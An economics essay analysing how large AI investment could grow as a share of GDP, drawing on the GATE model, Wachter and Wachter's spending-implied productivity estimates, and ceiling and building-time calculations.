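### GATE's $25 trillion

In the GATE model, an imaginary planner divides world output each year between consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, and research on hardware and software, trying to make people as well off as possible over time. According to Epoch AI, the planner may put more than 10 percent of world GDP into compute, roughly 50 times the level in March 2025, when the model came out. With the default settings, the planner immediately puts about 20 percent of world output into AI. Potlogea and Ho, who worked on the model, give a figure of 24 percent,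 or $25 trillion, for 2025.

The incentive to invest this much comes mainly from the value of the work AI could do. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that value. If spending $25 trillion could bring full automation forward by one year, and that year were worth $50 trillion, the investment would break even with a 50 percent chance of success. With a 10 percent chance, the expected gain would be only $5 trillion.

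Potlogea and Ho tested whether more realistic assumptions would lower the initial investment. Letting the planner ignore most of the wider benefits of research barely changed it. Adding a 50 percent chance that AI could never automate more than 30 percent of tasks reduced it from 24 to about 15 percent of world output. That is still more than 20 times actual spending in 2026, but this planner gives full automation a 50 percent chance, and investors who considered it much less likely would spend much less.

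Epoch AI itself calls the model's immediate jump to 20 percent of output unrealistic, and it calls the $25 trillion figure dubious in its article on building times. Potlogea and Ho consider the model's forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and can't fully explain why actual investment is so much lower than the model's optimum. They still think the result is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

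The model leaves out robots, which AI would need for physical work, so it underestimates the cost of automation. It also leaves out technological progress outside AI, so it underestimates future growth. Some AI researchers think the model is too conservative because it leaves out the possibility that AI systems could improve their own software very quickly without much more hardware.

In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised the model but questioned its fixed elasticity between tasks, because AI that at first helps experienced workers could later replace or supervise them. He also wanted a clearer account of the trade-off between training larger models and running existing ones, and an analysis of taxes and subsidies.

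Golub's most important point for the investment figure is that actual companies have different incentives from the planner. They ignore benefits that go to others, which can lead them to invest too little. They also ignore harms such as loss of control of weapons, biological hazards and political instability, so slower development might be better for society. A race to dominate the market can lead them to spend too much. Companies could therefore invest more or less than is socially optimal, even if GATE described the technology perfectly.

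Other assumptions about AI give much lower optimal rates. *AI worsens climate change* adds AI to a standard model of the economy and the climate. If AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, the optimal AI investment rate in 2100 is between 3.3 and 3.7 percent of output, depending on climate policy. If AI resembles a new industrial revolution and raises growth in GDP per person to about 4 percent a year, the optimal rate is between 5.1 and 12.7 percent. GATE's figure is much higher mainly because it assumes that AI will eventually do all work.

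### What companies' spending implies

Wachter and Wachter infer from actual investment how much productivity companies must expect from AI. In their model, the most profitable amount of AI capital rises in proportion to the AI sector's productivity.

They take the 2022 spending of the five largest investors, $155 billion, as the amount that replaced worn-out equipment. If AI capital loses 25 percent of its value a year, the stock was then worth $620 billion. They put the companies' total spending from 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion, which gives:

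productivity multiple = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 1 − 0.25) ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.25) = 2.7

In this calculation, the companies spend about $1.2 trillion to raise the stock from $620 billion to $1.67 trillion. They spend the other $1.25 trillion replacing equipment over the next three years. A stock that large makes sense only if the AI sector has become about 2.7 times as productive.

The companies have not announced their total spending for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated it at $1,090 billion. If spending instead stayed at its 2026 level, the multiple would be about 2.4, so the general conclusion doesn't depend much on that estimate.

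For the years after 2027, they assume a 50 percent chance in each of two years that AI productivity will jump by the same factor again. The last column divides their figures for later AI investment by US GDP in each scenario, which is 2025 GDP plus that scenario's growth.

| Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI investment per year afterwards | Share of US GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
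| None | 25% | 5% | $441 billion | 1.4% |
| One | 50% | 20% | $1,186 billion | 3.2% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | $3,192 billion | 6.6% |

AI investment settles below 7 percent of GDP even after three jumps in total, though it can be far higher while companies are expanding. If companies could build instantly, a jump in 2029 would lead them to invest $5.8 trillion that year, almost exactly the amount needed to raise the US investment rate from its present level to 40 percent. With no further jump, annual investment falls to less than half the level estimated for 2027, because companies have already built what they need and only replace it.

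Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* treats the case without further jumps as the most useful for decisions and the other two as unlikely extremes. Those two have a combined probability of 75 percent in the model, but only because Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 percent chance to represent maximum uncertainty rather than estimating it from evidence.

The calculation shows what companies must believe if their spending is rational, but not whether those beliefs are correct. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could reflect a bubble, or a race in which each company builds as if it will win most of the market. Windfall Trust points out that in either case the productivity estimate would be too high. Using the estimate to argue that returns will stay high would also be circular, because it assumes that companies have forecast their returns correctly. It is better evidence that well-informed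 companies currently expect a large change.

### What a higher ceiling would buy

AI spending has grown so fast that the exact ceiling matters less than it might seem. Suppose AI investment starts at 3 percent of GDP and its share doubles every year. The time it takes to reach a ceiling is:

years = log₂(ceiling ÷ starting share)

The last column of the table shows the amount of computing that companies would buy each year by then, assuming that a dollar buys 35 percent more computing every year, a rate Aschenbrenner used. The column doesn't account for GDP growth until then.

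| Ceiling, share of GDP | Years to reach it | Computing bought per year, compared with the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.7 | 6 times |
| 20% | 2.7 | 15 times |
| 40% | 3.7 | 41 times |

Doubling the ceiling adds one more year of rapid growth. The starting share matters even less, since starting from Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast average of 3.6 percent would make every date about three months earlier.

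A higher ceiling allows more extra years of growth when spending grows more slowly. Wachter and Wachter expect the five companies' spending to grow by 44 percent in 2027, after roughly doubling in 2026. If AI's share of GDP grew 44 percent a year, it would reach 10 percent after 3.3 years and 20 percent after 5.2, so raising the ceiling from 10 to 20 percent would allow almost two more years of growth.

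Once AI spending reaches its ceiling as a share of output, it can grow only as fast as output. While the share doubles each year, companies' annual purchases of computing grow 2.7-fold a year. If output then grows 3 percent a year and computing per dollar keeps improving 35 percent a year, purchases grow 39 percent a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes 14 years instead of less than five.

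An economy with a ceiling of 20 percent would still buy twice as much computing as one with a ceiling of 10 percent. At 39 percent annual growth, the second economy would reach any given level of purchases about two years after the first. That delay could matter a great deal if countries were racing to develop advanced AI or if a particular amount of computing led to a breakthrough, but it would matter much less to a forecast for 2050.

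Building times would probably slow the growth in AI spending before it reached a ceiling of 20 or 40 percent of GDP. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. On this basis, it expects OpenAI to own $1 trillion worth of compute around 2035, instead of around 2030 on the earlier trend. The size of the delay is uncertain, and Epoch AI also mentions eight months and even four months per tenfold increase.

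Investors also want to see results before they commit more money. Epoch AI expects them to expand in steps of perhaps tenfold and to check returns after each one. Private companies can't keep investing for decades at low returns, as Chinese local governments and Soviet ministries could. High AI spending in the United States would therefore last only if AI revenue grew with it and kept paying to replace short-lived chips.

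### If AI makes the economy grow faster

Aschenbrenner's suggestion of $10 trillion a year assumed that AI would raise economic growth, which makes the figure considerably more plausible. At 2025 output, $10 trillion is almost a third of US GDP. If output grew 20 percent a year, it would double in just under four years, and $10 trillion would then be about 16 percent of GDP. Households could also consume more each year while a larger share of output went to investment, as happened in China.

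Faster economic growth would only partly restore the earlier growth in computing. If output grew 20 percent a year and AI's share of GDP stayed constant, purchases of computing would grow 62 percent a year, compared with 39 percent under slower output growth and 170 percent while AI's share was doubling.

A fast-growing economy would also need more ordinary capital, such as factories, homes and power lines. By the earlier formula for keeping capital in proportion to output, growth of 8 percent would use up a 40 percent investment rate and leave nothing for AI. At 20 percent growth, the required rate would be 76.5 percent, so the economy would have to produce far more with each unit of ordinary capital. AI might make that possible by running factories around the clock or designing cheaper buildings. Otherwise ordinary capital would become scarce, its return would rise, and it would compete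 with chips for investment.

Timing is a further difficulty, because the planner in GATE spends heavily on compute years before AI adds much to output. It does so knowing how valuable automation will be. Actual companies would have to raise that money from investors who don't know this, in an economy still growing at an ordinary pace. US growth did speed up in the third quarter of 2026, but the AI boom had raised demand much more clearly than what the economy could produce. Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effect on productivity had been small up to the middle of the year, and that the recent improvement in productivity probably began before generative AI spread.
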